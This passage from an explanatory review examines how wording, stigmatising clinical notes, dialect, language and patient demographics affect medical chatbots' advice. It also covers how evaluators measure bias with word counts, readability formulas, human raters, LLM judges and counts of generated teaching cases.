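| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7% | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 78.1% | −0.7 | −22.5 | −19.5 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.2% | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |

The paper's summary table prints −12.5 for DeepSeek's advice on visits, but its detailed results give −22.5, which also fits the average.

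Restricting the cases roughly halved GPT-4o's loss under colourful tone, from 10.11 points to an average of 5.4 across the three questions. Qwen's loss hardly shrank, from 15.9 points to 14.8. MedGemma, Google's open medical model, was the steadiest but also the least accurate to begin with.

Random variation is unlikely to explain these losses, because re-running the original messages should give about the same accuracy as the first run. But DeepSeek's accuracy on visits fell by 21 to 24 points under all four rewrites, including the one that only changed "he" to "she". A drop this uniform may reflect an unnoticed difference between the runs rather than sensitivity to wording.

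The 2026 benchmark gives little support to the earlier finding about women. Most differences in accuracy between female and male patients weren't significant. The exception was MedGemma, which was less accurate for women when judging whether a patient needed a visit. But this analysis counted all errors together, so it could have missed a difference in how often models wrongly denied care.

Agreement among physicians doesn't guarantee that a rewrite is medically neutral either. In one case, a patient in treatment reported a week of pain and "difficulty swallowing", and the uncertain version changed the quoted phrase to "some difficulty swallowing". Physicians recommended a visit and tests for both versions, but four of the five models dropped both recommendations after the rewrite. The word "some" might suggest a milder problem, but not one mild enough to ignore.

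### Why one study found too little care and the other too much

The 2025 study emphasised a shift towards self-care, while the 2026 benchmark found that models recommended too much care. These findings can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. The 2025 study compared each model's advice with its own earlier advice and looked mainly for reductions in care. The 2026 benchmark compared the models with physicians and counted both missed and unnecessary care.

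Suppose physicians would send 50 of 100 patients to a clinic and a model sends 80. After the wording changes, the model no longer sends in five patients who need a visit, but it sends in ten more who don't. The 2025 method would record five wrong reductions in care. The 2026 method would also record that the model now sends 85 patients to a clinic, compared with the physicians' 50.

The form of the question probably matters too. In the first study, from 2025, the models wrote free replies, and a reply suggesting rest and fluids until an appointment could easily count as advice to manage at home. In the 2026 study, the models had to answer yes or no. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same models as the first study and cases from the same collections, but asked yes-or-no questions. The models almost never recommended self-care, while the 36 participating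 medical students did so about 37 percentage points more often. Since the older models also leaned towards too much care when asked directly, the form of the question is more likely to explain the difference than the change in models. This is an inference, because the clinicians and cases also differed somewhat between the studies.

The paper on the 2025 study warns against expecting wording to shift advice in a fixed direction, and the 2026 benchmark contains examples of shifts toward both less and more care. Hedging led four models to withhold care from the patient who had trouble swallowing. But when a rewrite of another patient's message about stomach pain after lunch changed "somewhat spicy" food to "possibly spicy", among other small changes, all five models recommended tests or referrals that the physicians considered unnecessary.

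### Stigmatising language in medical notes

When a doctor uses a chatbot, much of the prompt may come from other clinicians' notes, which sometimes contain stigmatising language. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this language on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Clinical experts wrote four neutral patient notes, one each for sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia (a disorder of widespread pain that no test can confirm). The researchers then replaced up to 21 phrases in each note with stigmatising versions. Seven expressed doubt, seven expressed blame and seven maligned the patient's character.

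| Type | Neutral wording | Stigmatising wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Maligning | "based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

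Each model chose among four treatments, which the researchers scored from 0 for the least intensive to 100 for the most. For sickle cell pain, the options ranged from ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, to a large dose of the opioid hydromorphone. The notes also came in 128 versions with different demographic details for the patient, so the researchers could compare the effects of wording and identity.

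All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment after reading stigmatising notes, although some hardly changed their choices for certain conditions. A single stigmatising sentence had a significant effect, and more sentences had a larger one. Sentences expressing doubt reduced treatment the most. The effect was largest in fibromyalgia, possibly because there are no test results to support the patient's account. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their choices the most and GLM-5.0 the least. Letting the most affected models reason at length reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, and having them rewrite the note in neutral language first worked less well.

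Stigmatising wording had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation. The comparison with race is uneven, because a note could contain up to 21 stigmatising phrases but mentioned the patient's race at most once. It would be fairer to compare the effect of a single stigmatising phrase with that of a single mention of race.

Huang and colleagues also overstate how well they isolated tone when they write that only the subjective framing changed. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same, but some other facts changed. The patient "sometimes" takes extra oxycodone in one version of a note and "frequently" overuses it in the other, and a doctor might reasonably prescribe opioids differently in the two cases. In another note, an examination that was difficult "due to severe pain" became one with which the patient was "uncooperative", which removed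 the reason for the difficulty. These changes probably account for some of the effect. Phrases such as "is insisting" are less of a problem because they leave the reported pain score the same.

Less intensive treatment isn't always worse. For knee pain, the highest score required both an MRI scan and a referral to a surgeon, though not every patient needs these. The study shows convincingly that loaded wording can change treatment, but it doesn't show how often the change harms the patient.

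This effect could produce racial inequality even in a model that ignores race. In the hospital notes Soetan studied, for example, "refused" appeared more often for Black patients than for White patients. Suppose that stigmatising wording appears in 20% of notes about Black patients and 10% of notes about White patients, and that it leads a model to undertreat one in five of the patients described this way. The model would then undertreat 4% of Black patients and 2% of White patients because of the wording. An evaluator who only swaps the race label in a neutral note would find no difference.

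### Dialect

More than 30 million people speak African American English, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which found that six open models tended to continue text in standard American English even when the preceding text was in the dialect. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this most strongly. A patient who says "I ain't had no chest pain" means they have had none, but a model that misread the double negative could record chest pain as a symptom.

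Research suggests that dialect can also affect answer quality. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared questions in African American English with the same questions in standard English and found gaps in accuracy and in the sophistication of the explanations. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) traced lower scores to particular grammatical features.

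Part of the problem may come from training with human feedback, in which developers often score answers with a reward model, a program that predicts human ratings. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models were 4% less accurate on average at predicting human preferences for text in African American English. The models also often scored such text below its standard English equivalent, which could train a chatbot to avoid the dialect.

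These four studies weren't about health advice. Tonneau and colleagues did include dialect in their test of health advice, but the direction of bias often depended on which signal of race they used. Dialect could plausibly affect the safety of medical answers, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

A direct test would be to rewrite patients' messages in the dialect and compare the chatbot's advice with physicians' answers. Speakers of the dialect should review the rewrites, because an LLM may produce a caricature or change the meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reduced this problem by using only examples that human annotators found natural and on which the models' predictions were stable.

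### Languages other than English

Differences between languages can be much larger than those between tones. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared clinical answers in English and Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria with relatively little text available for training. The study focused on small, compressed models that a clinic can run on its own computers, a realistic option where money is short or internet access is poor. It also tested a frontier model, one of the most capable available, on the same questions.

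Two fluent Hausa speakers independently scored all 128 responses against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. They rated each response's clinical correctness and language quality, checked whether it included suitable safety warnings, and recorded which language the model had used. For clinical correctness, a score of 2 meant correct and −1 meant actively harmful.

The local models scored an average of 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. If every answer had been either correct or harmful, these averages would mean that about 86% of answers were correct in English and 32% in Hausa. The actual percentages may have been different because answers could also receive scores in between.

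The frontier model answered the same questions competently in Hausa, so they could be answered well in that language. The local models' high score in English shows that they could handle much of the medicine. They failed in Hausa because they were both small and had learned the language poorly. The study's 128 responses, divided between two languages and several models, are too few to give precise error rates for each model, but a drop of 1.6 points on a three-point range is too large to dismiss.

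Neither a safety test in English nor a test of the frontier model in Hausa would have revealed this failure, so a clinic that plans to run a small model in Hausa has to test that model in that language.

Earlier research had pointed to a shortage of training text as a likely cause. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that more than 92% of the text used to train GPT-3 came from English sources. The paper tested models on medical tasks in 20 languages and found large performance gaps, particularly for the seven languages with little available text. This fits the earlier evaluations that DeVerna and colleagues cite.

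A model can do better in English at one step of a consultation and worse at another. *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) had three sizes of Qwen 2.5 interview simulated patients in Korean and English. The models diagnosed more accurately in English, but in Korean they collected more of the information that diagnostic guidelines call for, an advantage that scoring only the final diagnosis would have missed. In English they tended to ask repeatedly about a single symptom, which helped with the diagnosis but left other parts of the history unexplored.

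Many people also mix languages within a conversation. *SIM-UT* (2026) evaluated triage chatbots for WhatsApp users in India, where switching between Hindi and English is common. MedGemma directed every English conversation to the right level of care but had trouble with Hindi and with mixed Hindi and English. People may also write Hindi in Latin letters, which *Script Gap* (2025) treats as a separate variable in its evaluation of triage in Indian languages. A test set translated into formal Hindi would leave out both habits, so an evaluator should collect real messages from the people who will use the chatbot.

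## Checking explanations, summaries and tone for stereotypes

An evaluator who scores only a chatbot's conclusion, such as its diagnosis or triage level, can miss bias in the rest of the reply. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells two people with high blood sugar to ask their doctor about a higher insulin dose. It reassures one that insulin needs often rise over time. It tells the other, who lives in public housing, to stop skipping doses and eating fast food, although neither person mentioned doing so. Both replies give the same advice about insulin, but the second blames the patient because of an assumption about poor people.

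A chatbot's replies can also be colder or harder to read for some groups, and its summaries can play down their symptoms. If a summary changes "cannot get out of the bath alone" in a patient's record to "manages at home with some difficulty", no single word is offensive, but a reader will underestimate how much help she needs. Free text has no answer key, so the result of a test depends heavily on how the evaluator measures bias.

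### Word counts and sentiment scores

The easiest checks use simple software. A word count shows whether some words appear more often for one group. A sentiment score rates a text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), based largely on its words.

In *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025) examined AI-written discharge instructions for patients with HIV. They took data from 100 hospital encounters and submitted each one four times, changing only the patient's race or ethnicity. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B wrote the instructions. Sentiment, reading level and the 50 most common words didn't differ significantly between groups in any model. The number of named people, places and organisations differed across groups in GPT-4's instructions (p = 0.047), but no two groups differed significantly after correction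 for multiple comparisons.

This is reassuring about broad differences in tone, but the measures could easily miss a stereotype. The sentence "Patients like you often forget their tablets" contains no strongly negative word, and a phrase that appears in two of 100 letters won't affect a list of the most common words. The researchers also didn't pair the four versions of each encounter in their tests, which made small differences harder to detect. They acknowledge that 100 encounters may have been too few.

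Similar tools did detect a difference in summaries of long-term care records. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman made male and female versions of the records of 617 older people from a London local authority and had models summarise both. Gemma, an open Google model from 2024, described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared more often in the summaries about men. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any measure.

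Since councils allocate care according to need, describing a woman's needs in milder terms could mean she gets less help than a man with an otherwise identical record. Word counts give only indirect evidence that a summary has left something out. A more direct check is to list every need in the original record and count how many appear in each summary.

### Readability

Readability formulas estimate how hard a text is from the length of its words and sentences. The most common one is:

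Flesch Reading Ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text, and plain English scores about 60 to 70. Kondrup and Imouza (2025) used this formula in *Dr. Bias* to score 42,000 answers from Llama 3 8B. Each prompt described the patient's age group, sex and ethnicity. The average score was 5.9 for men, 4.8 for women and −3.5 for intersex people. American Indian and Alaska Native patients got the hardest text in all five medical areas tested, including mental health.

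These scores are so low that the measure is suspect. On a companion formula, the men's text scored a US school grade of 22.5, well beyond a university degree. Together, the two formulas imply an average sentence of about 41 words, which is very long for a chatbot. Chatbots often write bulleted lists without full stops, and software may count a whole list as one sentence. If that happened here, the gap may partly reflect how many lists the chatbot wrote for each group. Text that keeps repeating "American Indian or Alaska Native" will also score worse because the label has many syllables.

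The difference could still be real, and longer answers take more effort to read either way. An evaluator could find out whether the difference is real by removing the lists and identity labels, recalculating the scores, and then asking people from the affected groups to explain the advice in their own words.

### Trained human raters

People can recognise an unfair assumption that no word list contains. The rating method published with EquityMedQA, seven sets of health questions designed to provoke biased answers, is a good example to follow. Pfohl and colleagues, who developed the method, had raters judge a single answer, compare two answers to the same question, or compare the answers to two questions that differed in the patient's identity or circumstances.

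Raters also recorded the kind of bias they saw. The categories include stereotyped language, inaccuracy for some groups, failure to challenge a prejudiced question, and omission of the social causes of a health gap. The last category includes polite answers that still blame patients. For example, if someone asks why poor patients don't take their medicines, an answer that discusses only motivation and never mentions cost would count as biased.

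The method's results depend on how many people read each answer and how the evaluator combines their ratings. Only one in five raters noticed Med-PaLM 2's error about skin thickness. If each rater has a 20% chance of spotting a problem, a majority of three raters will spot it only 10% of the time, while at least one of five will spot it 67% of the time. Flagging an answer after a single objection also produces more false alarms, so a second group should review the flagged answers.

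Human raters can only find a stereotype if the test gives the model an opportunity to use one. In *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two paediatric physicians rated seven chatbots' answers to questions about childhood obesity, without knowing which model had written each answer. None of the 126 answers contained stigmatising language, but the questions described the patient only as "a 10-year-old child", with no race or class to stereotype. The raters also found that most answers ignored social causes such as access to food. The best model, Qwen-3.5 Plus, mentioned at least one social cause in 39% of its answers, and GLM-4.7 never mentioned any.

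The researchers then asked which of two children was more likely to become obese, with "all other conditions" equal. When both children had the same risk factor, the chatbots chose the low-income child over the high-income child in 40 of 42 decisions. Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the Black child over the White child in all six versions of the question, while ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.3 Instant, rated them equally every time.

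Obesity is more common among Black and low-income children in the United States, so these choices reflect real averages, but they are still hard to justify for two children who supposedly differ in nothing else. Few parents would ask this question, and it pushes a model towards choosing one child. It would be more informative to ask why a particular child is gaining weight, vary the family's background, and count how often the explanation blames the parents.

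### Deciding what a difference means

Even when trained people find a clear difference, it may have opposite interpretations. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing care plans for one scenario, in which a heart patient insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. They varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and home area, and generated 100 plans for each of the 96 combinations. Two researchers then recorded which of eight themes each plan contained.

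Nearly every plan included emotional support, whoever the patient was, but other themes varied. Plans for rural patients were 23% more likely to involve the family than plans for urban patients, and plans for women were 10% less likely to include safety management than plans for men. Since 89% of all plans included safety management, the rates were roughly 94% for men and 85% for women. The model may have underemphasized women's safety, or it may have treated angry men as more dangerous than angry women. Researchers can't tell which from a count of themes, but they might be able to by reading what the plans propose to do about safety.

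Two experienced nurses also rated 500 of the plans on a five-point scale. On average, they rated men's plans 0.34 points higher for safety than women's, and low-income patients' plans 0.33 points higher for completeness than middle-income patients'. Bai and colleagues conclude that plans for socially advantaged groups were less safe, but their results don't support this as a general pattern. Urban patients' plans scored only 0.09 points lower than rural patients', and income made no significant difference to safety. The study tested one scenario and one model, so it provides evidence that GPT-4's plans varied with the patient's background but can't reliably show which groups get worse nursing advice.

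### A second model as judge

Reading thousands of explanations takes a lot of work, so many researchers have another LLM do it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) did this in the experiment that added demographic descriptions to medical exam questions. Six models answered each of 150 questions without a description and with each of six combinations of race and sex. GPT-4o mini then compared each explanation written with a description to the one the same model wrote for that question without it.

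The judge flagged 3,128 of the 5,400 explanations (58%) for stereotyped reasoning. It classed 514 of these as unsupported links between a group and a disease, 253 as assumptions about lifestyle and 193 as assumptions about mental health. But it classed 1,932 as "Other", and no clinician checked any of them.

One published example gives a reason to doubt the total. The original question described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. The software added "a 45-year-old white male" before this, so the prompt described two different patients. MedGemma changed its diagnosis, and the judge attributed the change to a stereotype about White men and tumours. The contradictory prompt is at least as likely to have caused it.

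The study also didn't measure how often the judge would flag a stereotype when the patients didn't differ. To measure this, an evaluator should give the judge pairs of explanations from identical prompts, falsely tell it that the patients differed, and count how often it reports a stereotype. If it flagged 50% of these pairs, most of the study's 58% would be noise. The judge was also one of the six models tested, so it assessed its own explanations. The paper's answer-change rates are inconsistent too. The overall rate is 20.3%, but the six models' rates average 36%, and these figures should match because each model answered the same number of questions.

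Purkayastha and colleagues also measured drift, meaning how much an explanation changed across its seven versions. Software converted each version into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. MedGemma's explanations drifted least but received about twice as many stereotype flags as DeepSeek R1 Distill's. Drift shows only that an explanation changed, so it can help people choose which explanations to read but can't replace reading them.

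Judges work better on narrower tasks. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, researchers trained Llama 3 8B on intensive care notes in which people had labelled stigmatising language. It classified 97.2% of test notes correctly and found some stigmatising notes that the human annotators had missed. But accuracy alone can be misleading, because if only 3% of notes were stigmatising, a judge that never flagged anything would be 97% accurate. Evaluators also need the rates of missed cases and false alarms. According to George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026), performance depends heavily on the judge's size, its instructions and the type of note. Evaluators therefore need to retest a judge that works on doctors' notes before using it on a chatbot's replies.

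An August 2026 preprint used automated detection on a much larger scale. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) reports that the researchers ran 107 models on 35 clinical tasks and searched the models' written reasoning for stigmatising terms. They found at least one in 84% of the 3,745 combinations of model and task, but the average rate of stigmatising language was only about 2%. The rate was higher in models designed to reason at length (2.35%) than in others (1.70%).

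Some of these terms probably came from the patient notes the models read. In about 20% of the combinations, the models amplified the stigma already in the notes, which is more worrying because they weren't just repeating what they read. Models that used more stigmatising language also tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.30). Yesil Science treats the lower accuracy as a consequence of the bias, but weaker models may simply be both less accurate and more likely to use stigmatising language.

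### Stigma in stories about illness

A model can give unprejudiced answers when asked about prejudice directly and still reproduce it when writing about a person. *Lo stigma sociale di certe diagnosi e l'incognita IA* (Bucci, 2026) describes a July 2026 study in *Nature Health* in which Xi Wang, Yujia Zhou and Guangyu Zhou compared the two situations. They first gave six LLMs standard questionnaires about stigma, including an item that blamed mental illness on a lack of self-discipline. The models' answers were less stigmatising than a benchmark based on 56,612 people.

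The researchers then had the models complete 51 short stories in English and Chinese. In an example from SafetyNews' *AI Chatbots play growing role from hiring to health care* (2026), a shared flat has a spare room and an applicant called Nick "seems ideal". Depending on the version, Nick says he is healthy, is HIV-positive or has a mental health condition. The model continues the story after the roommates have discussed him in private. It was more likely to have them welcome Nick if he was healthy. In other stories, well-qualified characters with a health condition were less likely to join a work project or win a student award.

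Across 61,200 completions, the models were 13 to 17 times more likely to write a negative story about a character with a health condition than about a healthy one. Among 399 people given the same scenarios, the figure was up to 23 times. Bucci's statement that models tend to show more prejudice in concrete situations is true only in comparison with the models' own questionnaire answers. The models appear to have been less biased than people on both the questionnaire and the stories.

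The multiples are hard to interpret without knowing how often healthy characters got a negative story. If they got one 5% of the time, 13 times as often would be 65%. If the 13 is instead a ratio of odds, as is common in such studies, the rate would be 41%. Either gap would be large, but the gap could be much smaller if healthy characters almost never got a negative story.

A model that writes that the roommates turned Nick down may be predicting the rejection without endorsing it, since some people do reject applicants with HIV. A tester could separate the two by asking the model what the roommates should do. Even a prediction could matter if someone asks a chatbot whether to tell an employer about a diagnosis, because an overly pessimistic model might discourage them.

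The type of stigma also depended on the illness. According to Bucci, the models linked HIV and psychiatric conditions with danger or social distance, and they linked back pain and high blood pressure with pity or reduced competence. A check for hostile language alone would miss pity and assumptions of reduced competence, which might lead a chatbot to explain less to a patient or offer fewer choices. None of the stories included a request for health advice, and each was a single prompt. Xi Wang told SafetyNews that the team plans to examine whether the bias accumulates or gets corrected in longer conversations.

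### Mental health chatbots

Tone matters especially in mental health because the conversation is often the whole service. Early evidence on bias was mixed. *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health*, a 2024 review, warned that models could learn stigma from public writing about mental illness, but also cited evidence that clinicians saw less bias in LLM responses than in those of other clinicians. In *Can AI Relate* (2024), Saadia Gabriel and colleagues had GPT-4 reply to mental health posts from Reddit. Its replies to Black posters scored 2% to 15% lower on empathy than its replies to posters who were White or whose race was unknown, and its replies to Asian posters scored 5% to 17% lower. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current chatbots would need to be tested before these figures could be applied to them.

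Later studies tested chatbots for stigma towards particular diagnoses. In a 2025 test described by Stanford University (2025), researchers gave chatbots descriptions of people with different conditions and asked how willing they would be to work closely with each person and how likely that person was to be violent. The chatbots showed more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. This is compatible with the questionnaire results in *Nature Health*, since a model can show less stigma than the public overall and still show more towards schizophrenia than towards depression.

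Racial bias may also vary by diagnosis. Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025), in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and a medical model called NewMes-15 to diagnose ten hypothetical patients and plan their treatment. The cases stated the patient's race, implied it or left it unclear, and two psychologists rated the responses for bias from 0 to 3. Lutton (2025), in *Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows*, reports that the models were more likely to suggest inferior treatment when a patient was identifiably Black, and that the bias was greatest for schizophrenia. The ten cases covered several conditions, with very few cases for each, so the ranking of diagnoses is much less certain than the finding that some treatment plans differed by race.

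In conversations about addiction, a chatbot may repeat stigmatising words from the user. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* cites a study in which several models often used labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic", particularly when the prompt contained them. Some people choose these words for themselves, so repeating them isn't always disrespectful. An evaluator should therefore test each question with and without the label, and count replies that repeat the user's label separately from replies that introduce one.

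## Checking teaching cases, simulated patients and feedback

Bias in a chatbot can affect patients indirectly, through the doctors it helps to train. A student who learns a false idea from a generated case, a simulated patient or automated feedback may apply it years later to patients who have never used a chatbot.

### How a set of cases can mislead

Most of the research concerns written material. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 studies in which LLMs wrote cases for students. Exam questions built around a case were the most common product (28 studies), followed by stand-alone cases (22) and scripts for simulation exercises (18). In 59 studies, the model worked from a prompt alone, without a textbook, guideline or example to follow.

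Suppose a lecturer asks a chatbot for ten cases of sarcoidosis, a disease that causes clumps of inflamed tissue, usually in the lungs, and all ten patients are Black women. Each case may be medically correct, but students who work through all ten may conclude that sarcoidosis is a disease of Black women, and think of it too late when a White man has the same symptoms.

Even a moderate skew in teaching cases can distort what students learn. For example, if a group made up 12% of the population and 40% of the people with a disease, its members would be about five times as likely as everyone else to have it. A student who saw the group in 60% of cases, and assumed the cases were representative, would conclude that its members were eleven times as likely to have it.

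Exams may encourage students to learn such links. Andrew and Montalbano (2025), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, cite research in which students noticed race more in US licensing-exam questions than in lectures. In one popular question bank, 20% of questions gave the patient's race or ethnicity, but this information was central to the answer in fewer than 10% of those. Andrew and Montalbano argue that students learn to treat race as a shortcut to the right answer.

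### Counting the patients

Misrepresentation is a group's share of the generated patients minus its share of real patients. To measure it, an evaluator repeatedly asks the chatbot for patients with the same disease, using new conversations and several wordings because one wording may produce an unusual mix. The evaluator then records each patient's race and sex and finds the real shares in studies of people with the disease. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the example of HIV. If 60% of the generated patients are Black, compared with 40% of real patients, the misrepresentation is +20 percentage points.

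Whether +20 points means anything depends on the number of cases. If a model picked Black patients at exactly the real rate *p*, the share in a set of *n* cases would still vary, with a standard deviation of:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For *p* = 40% and *n* = 50, this is 6.9 points, and chance will usually move the share by up to about twice that in either direction. The table shows the range that would contain the share for at least 95% of sets.

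| Cases in the set | Share of Black patients if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% to 70% |
| 50 | 26% to 54% |
| 1,000 | 37% to 43% |

If 40% of real patients with a disease are Black, a fair model writing 50 cases would produce 30 or more Black patients only about 0.3% of the time. A surplus of 20 points is therefore good evidence of a skew, though the data are consistent with a skew of anywhere from about 6 to 34 points. A surplus of ten points is much weaker evidence, because a fair model would produce one at least that large in about 10% of sets. An evaluator who checked a fair model on 18 diseases with the same real share would expect to find about two such surpluses. A set of ten cases is almost useless for detecting a skew.

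Some generated cases don't state the patient's race or sex, which can distort the count, so the evaluator should report how many there are instead of quietly dropping them. Some models also produce near-copies of the same case, and 50 near-copies provide little more evidence than a single case. Docking and colleagues checked for this by comparing the words in pairs of cases, and found that fewer than 0.1% of pairs were near-duplicates.

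### GPT-4's cases

The method comes from Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*. They wrote ten prompts asking for a patient with a named disease and ran each prompt 100 times for each of 18 diseases. They chose 1,000 cases per disease to have an 80% chance of detecting a misrepresentation of seven points.

The racial mix of GPT-4's patients differed significantly from the US figures for all 18 diseases. Of its 1,000 patients with sarcoidosis, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. Women and people of African ancestry do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 exaggerated the difference. Of the rheumatoid arthritis patients whose gender it stated, 97% were women. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women about equally, it wrote mostly about men. Hispanic and Asian patients were generally too rare,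 except in cases of tuberculosis and hepatitis B, where they were too common.

When the prompt came from a medical educator in Canada or Norway, GPT-4 wrote about more White patients for most diseases. But whichever country the prompt named, its sarcoidosis patients were still disproportionately Black and its hepatitis B patients disproportionately Asian.

Zack and colleagues also ran identity-swap tests on 19 expert-written teaching cases. In one case, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat caused by glandular fever. GPT-4 put glandular fever first for every White patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the others, it put gonorrhoea first. If a school asked a chatbot to write the answers as well as the cases, a student marked against an answer like that would learn to suspect a sexually transmitted infection partly because of race.

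Not all the results were as expected. GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging 9% less often for Black patients than for White patients, but in a separate set of cases it was most likely to judge that White men were exaggerating their pain. No group consistently got the least accurate diagnoses.

### Newer models that reason first

Docking and colleagues repeated the case-writing test with two reasoning models released in early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and the researchers wanted to know whether this would produce a more realistic mix of patients. They used the same 18 conditions, specified a US population, and generated 1,000 cases per condition with each model, or 36,000 in all.

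The table gives the misrepresentation in percentage points. Each median is the middle value across the 18 conditions, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
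| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

A median of +44 points is very large. If 30% of real patients with a disease were Black, 74% of the invented patients would be. Both models invented too many Black patients with conditions such as sarcoidosis, lupus, pre-eclampsia and high blood pressure. Both also tended to exaggerate the majority gender's share of patients. If 55% of people with a disease are men but 90% of a model's patients are, the misrepresentation of women is −35 points.

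The researchers treated a gap of more than 20 points as large enough to matter in practice. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but thresholds of 10 and 30 points led to the same conclusions. The threshold is more informative than the significance tests, because the difference in racial mix was statistically significant for every condition.

| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
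| Conditions with a gap above 20 points for at least one race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with a gap above 20 points for gender | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median misrepresentation of Black patients | +15 | +44 | +31 |

The reasoning models clearly did no better than GPT-4 on race, and seem to have done worse. But the GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, and Docking and colleagues didn't rerun GPT-4 with their own prompts. Their prompts stated that the patients were American, which should, if anything, have helped the newer models match American figures.

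To look for a cause, the researchers read DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for 20 randomly chosen cases. When the model chose a patient's race or sex, it cited links such as a disease being "more prevalent in" a group, but never gave a percentage. Docking and colleagues suggest that reasoning may strengthen stereotypes by stating these links explicitly. Twenty cases from one model can't establish that, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides reasoning. A better test would run one model on the same prompts with reasoning switched on and off.

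The comparison also covers only the United States, and its categories leave out Native American, multiracial, nonbinary and transgender patients. Neither study tested the leading models of December 2026.

### Is the typical case a bias or a teaching choice?

Docking and colleagues point out that the models may be writing prototypes, meaning the most typical patient, instead of a representative sample. This could explain at least some of the cases where the models exaggerated the majority gender. If 60% of people with a disease are women, the typical patient is a woman. A model that writes this patient in 100 separate conversations will produce 100 women and a misrepresentation of +40 points, although a teacher who asked for one case would have no reason to complain.

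The prototype explanation doesn't fit the results for race as well. Black Americans have high blood pressure at a higher rate than other Americans, but most Americans with high blood pressure aren't Black, so the typical patient isn't either. The phrase "more prevalent in" suggests that the model may have confused the group with the highest rate of a disease with the group that most patients belong to. For example, if a disease affected 55% of a group that makes up 12% of the population, and 45% of everyone else, only 14% of patients would belong to that group. The prototype explanation also doesn't account for why GPT-4 favored men in diseases that affect both sexes equally.

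Teachers have good reasons to use typical patients. Some links between ancestry and disease are real and help with diagnosis, and beginners need to learn the usual pattern before the exceptions. Andrew and Montalbano accept that an exam for doctors who will work in the United States may reasonably include a Black patient with sickle cell disease, but they object to a set of cases in which only Black patients have it. They also recommend mentioning race and ethnicity in more cases, including cases where these don't affect the answer, so that students stop treating them as clues.

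A mix of patients that matches the population isn't always the best one for teaching. A lecturer might make three of ten sickle cell patients Greek, Indian and Saudi so that students remember to consider the disease in those groups. That set would misrepresent American sickle cell patients, but deliberately and for a good reason. A school should therefore write down the mix it wants before generating any cases, then compare the cases with both that target and real patients. Using a prototypical patient is much easier to justify in a first lecture than throughout a bank of 500 questions, because students can't tell which patterns in the bank a teacher chose and which the model produced by default.

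### Few schools check, and models correct themselves badly

Most researchers who generate teaching cases don't check them for bias. Of the 72 studies that Zouakia and colleagues reviewed, 62 evaluated the material in some way, but only eight assessed bias and four tested for it statistically. One of the four was the Chinese study of five patient characteristics, in which the models over- or under-represented minority and poorer patients depending on the disease.

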